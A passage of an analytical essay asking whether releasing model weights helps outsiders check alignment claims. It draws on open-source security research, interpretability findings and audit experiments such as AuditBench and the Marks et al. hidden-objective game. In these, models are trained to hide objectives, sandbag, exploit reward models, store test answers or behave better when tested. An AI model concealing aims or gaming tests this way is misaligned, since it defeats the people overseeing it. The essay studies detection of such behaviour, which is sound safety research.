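| Typical severity of a published flaw, out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of published flaws rated highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of published flaws still without a repair | 18% | 30% |

The open products did better on all three measures, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). With only 17 products, Schryen could have missed a moderate real difference, so his study is weak evidence that open and closed products are equal.

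Schryen found larger differences between individual products. Microsoft had left 4% of the published flaws in Office 2003 unrepaired, but 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. None of the open products had more than about 26% unrepaired. He concluded that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether its code was open, although open development seemed to prevent the worst neglect.

For 12 of the 17 products, the number of published flaws rose at a steady rate, with no sign that reviewers were running out of flaws to find. Schryen also cited research on OpenBSD, where flaws in the original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, so Heartbleed's two years in public view were not unusual.

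Firefox 2 had 167 published flaws and Internet Explorer 7 had 74, though the two browsers came out within a week of each other. Schryen did not count how many people had examined each product, so, as with OpenSSL, a higher total may only mean that people searched harder.

### Bounty hunters

Bug bounties provide better information about who is looking for flaws. A company offers rewards to outsiders who report security flaws, and its payment records show how many people succeeded and when. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for other organisations, using data from its launch in December 2013 to February 2016.

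In the study, the number of rewarded bug reports rose slightly faster than the number of researchers in a programme. It grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, with an uncertainty of about 0.03, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many rewarded reports.

Individual researchers soon reached their limits. A few found many bugs in a single programme, but large totals were rare and there appeared to be a ceiling. The paper's text puts this ceiling at about 40 bugs, while a caption puts it at about 400. Maillart and colleagues took the pattern as support for an earlier theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball that each tester's particular skills and habits expose some bugs and miss others. Once researchers have found the bugs that suit them, finding more becomes much harder. Maillart and colleagues therefore advised companies to put more effort into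 recruiting new people than into keeping those who had already done well.

Researchers also had a financial reason to move on to other programmes. Within one programme, total rewards grew as a researcher found more bugs, but the chance of finding each further bug fell faster, so the expected payoff declined. Across all programmes, the expected payoff kept rising slowly. Researchers who spread their work over several programmes could therefore expect to earn more than those who studied one product in depth.

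The rate of discoveries in a typical programme fell roughly as *t* to the power −0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By the tenth week the rate was about 40% of the rate in the first week, and by the hundredth it was about 16%. In the simplest of the paper's regressions, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. A product can therefore lose its reviewers to a newer one while it still has flaws.

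Variety among researchers cannot by itself explain the exponent of 1.10, because even if every researcher found completely different bugs, the total would rise only in proportion to their number, an exponent of 1. Maillart and colleagues suggest that active researchers draw in others. Alternatively, large, badly written or generous programmes may both attract more researchers and give each of them more to find. The study compares different programmes and did not assign researchers to them at random, so the exponent may not measure the effect of adding researchers to a programme.

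Still, even an exponent close to 1 would be good evidence that testers search in different ways. If they all searched in the same way, they would keep finding the same bugs, and the total number of distinct bugs would level off as more testers joined. The bounty results give less support for publishing code. Twitter, for example, ran one of the programmes while keeping most of its code private, and outsiders still found flaws in its service.

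### What project histories record

Large open-source projects record every change to their code, including who made it and often who approved it. Researchers have used these records to check whether files that more people worked on had fewer vulnerabilities, and in most cases found that they had more.

*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) tested Linus's law against the opposite view, that too many cooks spoil the broth, using the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux. Meneely's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the analysis. It covered 10,454 kernel files that 557 developers had changed in the 16 months before release. About 3% of these files later turned out to have a vulnerability.

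On average, 5.0 developers had changed each vulnerable file, compared with 2.2 for the others. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But these files were rare and accounted for only 9.5% of vulnerable files. Files were also more likely to be vulnerable if groups of developers who otherwise worked separately had all worked on them. Meneely found the same general pattern in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic.

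These figures count only people who changed a file, so they leave out anyone who just read it. Each change can introduce an error, and the vulnerable kernel files had been changed an average of 14.2 times, compared with 4.0 for the others. The kernel study is therefore better evidence about the dangers of having many authors than about the value of having many reviewers.

In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes.

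Code that handles passwords or accepts data from untrusted sources is more likely to contain a vulnerability, and a sensible team asks more people to check it. Vulnerable code can therefore have more reviewers even if extra reviewers do not make code less safe. Adjusting for file size only partly corrects for this, because a short file can still perform a risky task.

Closer attention also raises the number of flaws found, as it did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed. If two files are equally flawed, the one that more people examine will probably have more known flaws.

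Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, dealt with part of this problem by looking only at changes that contained a security flaw. From 404,878 reviews in Chromium OS, a related operating-system project, they collected 516 in which reviewers caught the flaw and 374 in which they missed it, then looked for features that distinguished the two groups. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with catching the flaw, and a ratio below 1 with missing it. The features have different units, so the sizes of their ratios can't be compared.

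| Feature of the review | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change was a bug fix | 4.55 |
| Reviewer's share of earlier reviews of the same file | 1.83 |
| Number of reviewers | 1.04 (not significant, p = 0.67) |
| Reviewer's total number of earlier reviews | 0.99 |
| Number of directories the change affected | 0.76 |

The number of reviewers had no detectable effect on whether the flaw was caught, and people who had done more reviews were less likely to catch it. The odds ratio of 0.99 is close to 1, but it applies to each additional review, and some reviewers had done hundreds. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers get tired or hurry, or that security requires skills that people don't learn from ordinary reviewing.

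Experience helped in the earlier Chromium study, but that study measured a different kind of experience. Meneely and colleagues asked whether reviewers had worked on security repairs, while Paul and colleagues counted all their previous reviews, whatever the subject. Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers familiar with the particular file were more likely to catch the flaw. The apparent contradiction disappears if relevant experience helps and a long record of routine approvals does not.

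Reviewers caught some types of flaw far more often than others. In Chromium OS, they caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can recognise from a line or two of code. They caught only 9 of 81 cases in which a program failed to check its input properly, and none of 13 in which it failed to verify that data were authentic. They were more likely to miss flaws that require a reader to run the program or understand how distant parts of it interact. Heartbleed, in which the program used a length supplied by an outsider without checking it, resembles the input errors that these reviewers usually missed.

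Although some studies of reviewer numbers have had null or negative results, *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers did better. It analysed 114 security problems that Chromium reviewers had caught or discussed and 71 that they had missed. This sample was much smaller than that of Paul and colleagues, and the two studies cover different projects. They have not established how large an effect, if any, going from two reviewers to four has on security.

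A study of ordinary bugs gives Linus's law more support. Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, examined 7,557 active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used the wording of developers' notes to estimate the fraction of changes that fixed bugs, and compared popular projects with less popular ones from the same organisation. Popular projects were those in the top 5% by number of stars, which users award to projects they like. Google's popular projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its others. Google is unlikely to have lower standards for its most visible work, so the natural explanation is that more users found more of the bugs.

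However, Amit and Feitelson normally treat a high rate of bug fixes as a sign of poor code. By that standard, they found higher quality in projects with fewer developers. Their argument about popularity assumes that projects from one organisation start out about equally good, and popular projects might also be more complicated or change faster. The same ambiguity affects the kernel and Chromium studies.

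### Number, variety and skill

An additional reviewer is most useful if they can find what the others would miss. If twenty reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. If all twenty rely on the same tool, and that tool has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the chance stays at 10% however many people run it.

Bounty programmes seem to benefit from large numbers of participants while ordinary code review does not, perhaps because bounty hunters choose their own targets and methods, whereas members of a team read the same change and often share the same training. The software engineer Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy partly because research on code inspection had found that reviewers beyond the first two to four discovered few additional bugs. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) argues that bounties would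 add little if outsiders searched in the same way as a company's own security staff. It cites a survey of 25 testers and bounty hunters that found important differences in how the two groups look for vulnerabilities.

When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of them found all seven, which supports using several reviewers. Developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate, so years of programming are a poor guide to who will find security flaws.

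The instructions reviewers receive can matter more than the number of reviewers. Çalikli and Bacchelli ran an online experiment on code review with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking participants to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Competent programmers can therefore miss flaws in code they read because they are checking for something else, so a large number of such readers is weak evidence that the code is secure.

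## What released weights show and what they leave out

The reviewers in those studies could read the code they were checking, but someone who downloads a language model gets a file of numbers, more than two trillion of them for the largest open-weight models. The Contents premise holds only if release gives outsiders what they need to check an alignment claim. That depends partly on how much they can learn from the numbers and partly on what the developer has not published. The released model may also differ from the one people use.

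### Source code and weights

Source code sets out a program's steps in a language people can read, so a programmer can tell what the lines that repaired Heartbleed do. People can't read weights this way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts AI models with ordinary apps. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that feature, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it uses one word rather than another. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, but the model's internal mechanisms form during training. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, sunlight and a trellis but can't predict the exact shape.

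Programmers can also usually agree on what counts as a bug. The published standard for the TLS heartbeat required programs to ignore any message whose stated length was too large, so OpenSSL clearly broke the rules. Few alignment claims come with a rule that precise. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how they should behave, but people must still judge whether a particular reply is consistent with it. Tests can also produce conflicting results. When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its misalignment tests, the model misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate automated audits. An outsider with the weights and only the first test would have concluded that the training had worked.

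The Heartbleed error was in one small part of OpenSSL, and a reviewer who reached it had most of the relevant code in view. A disposition may have no such location. Most recent research on this concerns neurons, small units of calculation inside a model. A neuron reacts to the text so far with a number, its activation *a*, and adds

*a* × *w*

to the model's running calculation, where *w* is a fixed list of numbers taken from the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A tendency to flatter people or to conceal mistakes probably involves at least as many. Researchers may still be able to influence such a tendency through a few of them. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers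 used selected neurons to steer models' behaviour about as well as with methods that need extra training.

### How much researchers can read

Interpretability began with image-recognition models, where researchers found neurons that responded to recognisable things and could see how some of them fitted together. One neuron detected cars partly from the activity of other neurons that detected wheels underneath. But in language models, Amodei recalls, the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each represented one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet,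 a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which was his own. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. He also trained a version of that model with newer design features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

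Cammarata believes that language models are also much easier to read than researchers had thought. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what an auditor counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also reacts weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

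More systematic studies support part of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that researchers can trace a model's calculations through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied another Qwen model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they examined to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Using a description alone, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

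Shone and Dunlap, who worked in an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fires for two otherwise unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds the name John in both cases. Much of the earlier research relied on automated descriptions of neurons, and the one for this neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

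Goodfire examined the internals of Qwen, a model it did not train, and Anthropic's fellows did the same with Llama without needing Meta's permission. Their work is good evidence that published weights let outsiders learn things about a model that its replies would not reveal. It also weakens the version of Amodei's objection in which nobody can see inside a model.

Other researchers think Cammarata is too optimistic. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be reasonable, since they seem to measure different things. Someone could know roughly what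 each neuron responds to and still be far from understanding how the neurons work together to produce a reply.

### From explained neurons to a certified model

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, reports tests of 23 open models to see how many neurons each one needed per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 2% to 4% of those were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, nobody would understand roughly 6,000 to 11,000 of the contributions to each token.

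Even with a correct description of every neuron, an auditor could not certify the model. OpenSSL's reviewers could understand each line of the heartbeat code and still fail to notice that a check was missing. Similarly, a model that can write crime novels presumably needs neurons for lying and concealment, so finding them does not show that the model is dishonest. The auditor must work out whether and when the model uses them to deceive the person it is talking to. That depends on how neurons combine, and Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations matter.

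Certifying that a model has no hidden aim would require ruling out bad behaviour on every possible input. Amodei has a more modest goal: a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding problems such as deception and power-seeking. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Such a scan would make a lack of reported problems much more informative, but it wouldn't prove that there are none.

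Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not express in writing and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Two of the best-equipped teams therefore no longer make full understanding their main goal, though their decisions do not show that it is impossible.

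Lindsey's reasons also strengthen the case for white-box access. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who can record a model's internal activity will therefore have a growing advantage over people who can read only its text. But these models are closed, so outsiders can record their internal activity only if the developers give them access.

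Access to weights can help show whether "unlearning" methods, which developers sometimes use to remove dangerous knowledge from models, have worked. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap examined public models after attempts to make them unlearn hazardous cybersecurity facts, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only asked these models questions would have seen low scores and might have believed the facts were gone.

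### What the developer keeps back

James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), does not think publishing a model's weights makes it open. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls the practice "open distribution" because people can download and run the model but cannot see how its developer built it or what data it was trained on. He wants releases to meet the Model Openness Framework's highest class, Open Science, though his institute would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data instead of the data itself.

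A release of weights alone usually leaves out four kinds of record that would help someone check an alignment claim.

| What the developer keeps | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned a behaviour from examples, and whether the data included the test questions |
| Training code | Which behaviour the developer rewarded, and how |
| Earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | At what stage a behaviour appeared |
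| Internal test results | Which problems the staff found, including in versions they did not release |

Landay argues that these gaps rule out whole lines of research, such as how the training data shape a model's cultural assumptions, and he is right about that example. But Goodfire's researchers could still switch off parts of Qwen and measure the effect without having its training data. Stanford HAI makes a broader claim than Landay, that researchers without the data can only watch a finished system from outside and guess why it behaves as it does, which describes black-box access better than access to weights.

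Fully open models such as OLMo let researchers investigate where a behaviour came from. If OLMo overused the word "delve", a researcher could count how often the word occurs in the training data, see which documents contain it, and find the checkpoint at which the overuse began. They could then train a small model without those documents to see whether the overuse disappeared. However, an explanation of OLMo's behaviour may not apply to a stronger model with different training data.

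Checkpoints can also make the weights easier to interpret. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", where those letters no longer appear side by side. Someone with only the final weights might think the neuron detects unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap's auditing method also includes comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the base version, the model before retraining. Some developers publish a base version alongside the finished chatbot, which allows this comparison even without the rest of the training record.

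These omissions leave the model itself intact, so any hidden aim must be somewhere in the file, but the missing records could help people find it. For example, someone might train a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of ten tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible sequences, which is too many to try. Someone with the training data might find the right one quickly by searching for strange repeated phrases.

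That works only if the published data are complete. A developer who planted the phrase deliberately would leave out the relevant examples. Outsiders could prove the omission only by repeating the training, which hardly anyone can afford for a large model. Full documentation is therefore most useful against accidents and honest mistakes.

Some supporters of open weights concede part of Landay's point. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that open release lets outside researchers check a developer's claims against a model's behaviour. They acknowledge, however, that nobody can reproduce the training from the weights alone.

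### The published file and the product

Most people use AI through a website or an app, and the company that runs it adds to the model. It may put its own instructions ahead of the conversation, connect the model to email or a web browser, and block some requests and replies. A model that seems harmless when it can only write text may cause damage once it can send messages. A filter can make a badly behaved model look safe until somebody runs the model without the filter.

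The company may also run a different version of the model from the one it releases. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high score for its Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The version that came second was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not published. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. A researcher who studied the published Maverick would not have been examining the model that voters had liked.

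That dispute was about popularity, but the same thing could happen with an alignment claim. An outsider can check whether two downloaded copies of a model are identical by comparing the files. Users of a chatbot's website see only its replies, so they generally have to trust the company about which weights produced them. They can compare those replies with the published model's, but any difference may be due to the company's instructions and filters.

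People who run the weights on their own hardware avoid much of this problem because they choose the instructions, tools and filters themselves. They can use exactly the model that researchers examined. But many businesses retrain an open model before using it, and Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless, commonly used training data can weaken a model's safeguards. A good result for the original model therefore may not hold for the retrained version.

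The developers of the strongest models have not published the weights, but outsiders can develop methods on open models and hope that they also work on closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some do. Goodfire's results give some grounds for this, since Cammarata reports similar findings in open models of very different sizes and designs, up to Kimi K3.

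Although a method may carry over in this way, a verdict on one model does not apply to others. If auditors established that Kimi K3 had no hidden aim, they would learn very little about whether Claude or GPT-6 Astra had one, because each company trains its models differently. At most, they would know that some ways of training a capable model do not produce such an aim.

### Anderson's assumptions and a single hidden aim

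Anderson's theorem assumes so many bugs that luck with any one of them hardly matters. A model might have just one hidden aim. The chance that the aim goes undetected through *t* tests is still e^(−*Et*), where *E* is the chance that a single test exposes it, but there are no other bugs to average out the luck. Suppose testers run a million tests and see nothing wrong. If one test in 100,000 would expose the aim, the chance of missing it was less than 0.01%, but if only one in 100 million would, the chance was 99%. In the second case, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would act on the aim about once a day.

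The theorem may fit other flaws in language models better. Amodei writes that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and that people can discover them only by experiment. Because there are so many separate flaws, some harder to find than others, more testing should gradually make a model more reliable, much as Anderson described.

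He also assumed that bugs are independent, whereas one hidden aim could cause several kinds of bad behaviour. This might help reviewers, since any one symptom could lead them to the cause. But their tests may also all miss the aim for the same reason. If the aim leads the model to behave well whenever an input looks like a test, 10,000 good results from similar tests provide little more evidence than one. Results from different products may not be independent either. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a few open base models, so the same flaw can turn up in all of them.

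Anderson's third assumption was that testers find bugs at random. Ordinary software rarely behaves better because someone is testing it. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. If a model behaves better when tested, an aim that affects one conversation in 1,000 in ordinary use might never appear in a test. In that case *E* is zero for the testers, so the probability of missing the aim stays at 100% however many tests they run.

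Access to the weights could change that, because researchers can look for the aim without waiting for the right input. They can examine internal activity for signs of it, or strengthen particular neurons and see what the model does. In Anderson's theorem λ, the number of times harder a bug is to find without the source code, cancels out because secrecy slows attackers as much as testers. A hidden aim can do harm without any attacker having to find it, so withholding the weights slows the reviewers and gives the public nothing in return. (A secret trigger phrase is an exception, since an attacker who found it in the weights could use it.)

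This is a better argument for publishing weights than the comparison with Linux, but its strength depends on λ. For hidden aims, λ could be close to 1 if reviewers can make little use of the weights, or far above Anderson's 3 to 5 for mature software if only white-box methods can find them. Researchers can estimate λ by training hidden aims into models and comparing how often auditors find them with and without the weights.

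## What audits of model weights have detected

Nobody can count the flaws that reviewers of a released model have missed, so the record of released models can't show how good the reviewers are. Researchers therefore train a hidden aim or habit into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what was hidden, and record how often the auditors find it. These experiments test the Detection premise directly and allow a first, rough estimate of λ, the number of times harder an aim is to find without the weights.

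### Four teams and one hidden aim

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, sometimes give high scores to things that users don't want. Marks and colleagues taught a model about a list of such errors and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others on the list without being trained to, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. One symptom was a habit of adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They also trained the model to conceal this aim.

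Four teams searched for the aim. The three that found it had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages through an API. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the aim by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as the source of a method that does not involve looking inside the model. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the text may reveal what the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

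The game can't show how much the weights helped, because the winning teams also had the training data, and searching it was one of their methods. The fourth team may also have failed by chance. If access had made no difference, the single failure would still have fallen to that team one time in four. No team had the weights without the training data, which is what someone gets by downloading Llama or Kimi.

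A later audit comes closer to that position. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method that requires the weights to examine a version of the model that other researchers had rebuilt on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made several hundred versions of Llama, each with a known planted habit. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each version describe its own habit when asked a general question. Finally, they attached the adapter to models with habits that were not in the adapter's training data.

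Over 100 questions, the rebuilt model's answers described 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter attached, compared with two without it. None of the answers identified the cause of the habits, which was the model's goal of pleasing reward models, although a person who saw the 16 strange habits together might guess it.

Auditors did worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests of ability, and another team tried to identify those models. Ten methods, including some that examined the models' internal activity, failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on two of these models, and it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies. But it also reported this in 15.8% of replies for models with different planted habits, so an auditor who relied on a single reply would often accuse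 the wrong model.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare audit methods on many models. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, using four training procedures for each, which gave 56 models. The behaviours include agreeing with users who are wrong and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using a milder method for half of them and a more effective one for the rest.

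The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it listed ten suspected behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times in each set-up. The table gives the overall success rates for plain chat, the three best tools and the worst tool.

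| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text that is not laid out as a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent writes the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The agent alters internal activity to make the model more candid | 22.3% |

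None of the three best tools reads the model's internal activity. They succeeded because a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than plain chat.

Five of the tools read or altered internal activity, and they helped with only one of the four groups of models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for the other two groups. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

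White-box tools sometimes made a particular behaviour much easier to detect. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. An auditing agent using only chat discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with text completion, and in 15 with prefilling.

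Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers. The autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering also misled the agent, by making models claim faults they did not have. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor would probably learn more from the same evidence.

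In other ways, the benchmark is easier than a real audit. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses. All 56 models had one, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model without one. An outside researcher who published ten suspicions about every new model, most of them false, would soon lose the public's attention.

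Shenoy and colleagues gave their adapter to the same kind of agent and reached 59%, compared with 53% for the best other tool and 44% for the best other white-box tool. In Anderson's model, a fixed amount of testing finds a given bug with probability 1 − e^(−*Et*), and λ is the ratio between the values of *E* with and without the weights. Applying this loosely to the success rates of 59% and 53% gives a λ of about 1.2. Replacing the 53% with AuditBench's own 58.0% for text completion gives a λ barely above 1, and replacing it with the 35.5% for plain chat gives about 2. All these estimates are below the 3 to 5 that Anderson cited for source code, though they average over models that differ greatly in difficulty.

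Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) noticed in *WaXup* that an adapter of this kind quickly memorises the models it trains on. To improve it, they made extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models and asking for a description of both models' habits. On versions of AuditBench's behaviours in a smaller Qwen model, the share of replies that correctly named the behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. The gain in the hardest group was less than half a percentage point.

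The weights can still be useful to outsiders when λ is low, because the best "black-box" tools on AuditBench need more control than many companies allow. Text completion and user sampling only work if the auditor controls exactly what text reaches the model, but commercial APIs commonly wrap every message in a chat format. Someone who runs the weights themselves can remove that wrapping and use the three best tools in the table without knowing any interpretability.

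### Planted behaviour as a stand-in

These success rates apply to real models only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident in training. Planted behaviours may well be easier to find, because researchers usually install them by briefly training the model on a narrow subject. Earlier work found that such training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in a readable way. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that behaviours that develop more diffusely could be harder to detect.

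The adapter also works better when it is trained on a model that does not yet have the planted behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues normally trained it on such a model and then applied it to a version that had acquired the behaviour. For two behaviours, they instead trained it on a model that already had the behaviour, and the share of replies that revealed the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Outsiders who suspect that a developer's own training gave a model a bad disposition are often in this second situation, because they may have no version from before the disposition appeared.

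Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of training a quirk into a model affects how easily it can be detected. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each. Even so, tools that read internal activity usually found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. No method consistently made the quirk easiest to detect, but one often made it among the hardest. For that method, they worked the quirk into data from one of the original stages of OLMo's training, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a bad habit. They could do this only because Ai2 had published the data.

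Planting a behaviour crudely can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models with planted decision rules, for example about whether to buy a car. The original training had taught these models to answer only "yes" or "no" and had damaged their general ability to converse, so an auditor who asked one to explain its decision got no explanation. Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently. They also tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Its usefulness for recovering the rule improved most where general ability recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some audit tools fail on planted models because training has damaged the models.

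Training a model not to admit to a planted behaviour also makes that behaviour harder to find. Models have usually had no such training for habits they acquired by accident, so anyone who reads enough ordinary conversations may be able to spot those habits. The agent on AuditBench reliably caught flattery and self-promotion by chatting with the models, even though they would not admit to either.

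Few studies have tried audit tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched open-weight models' replies to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misread a short function in a user's program in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs were the cause. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

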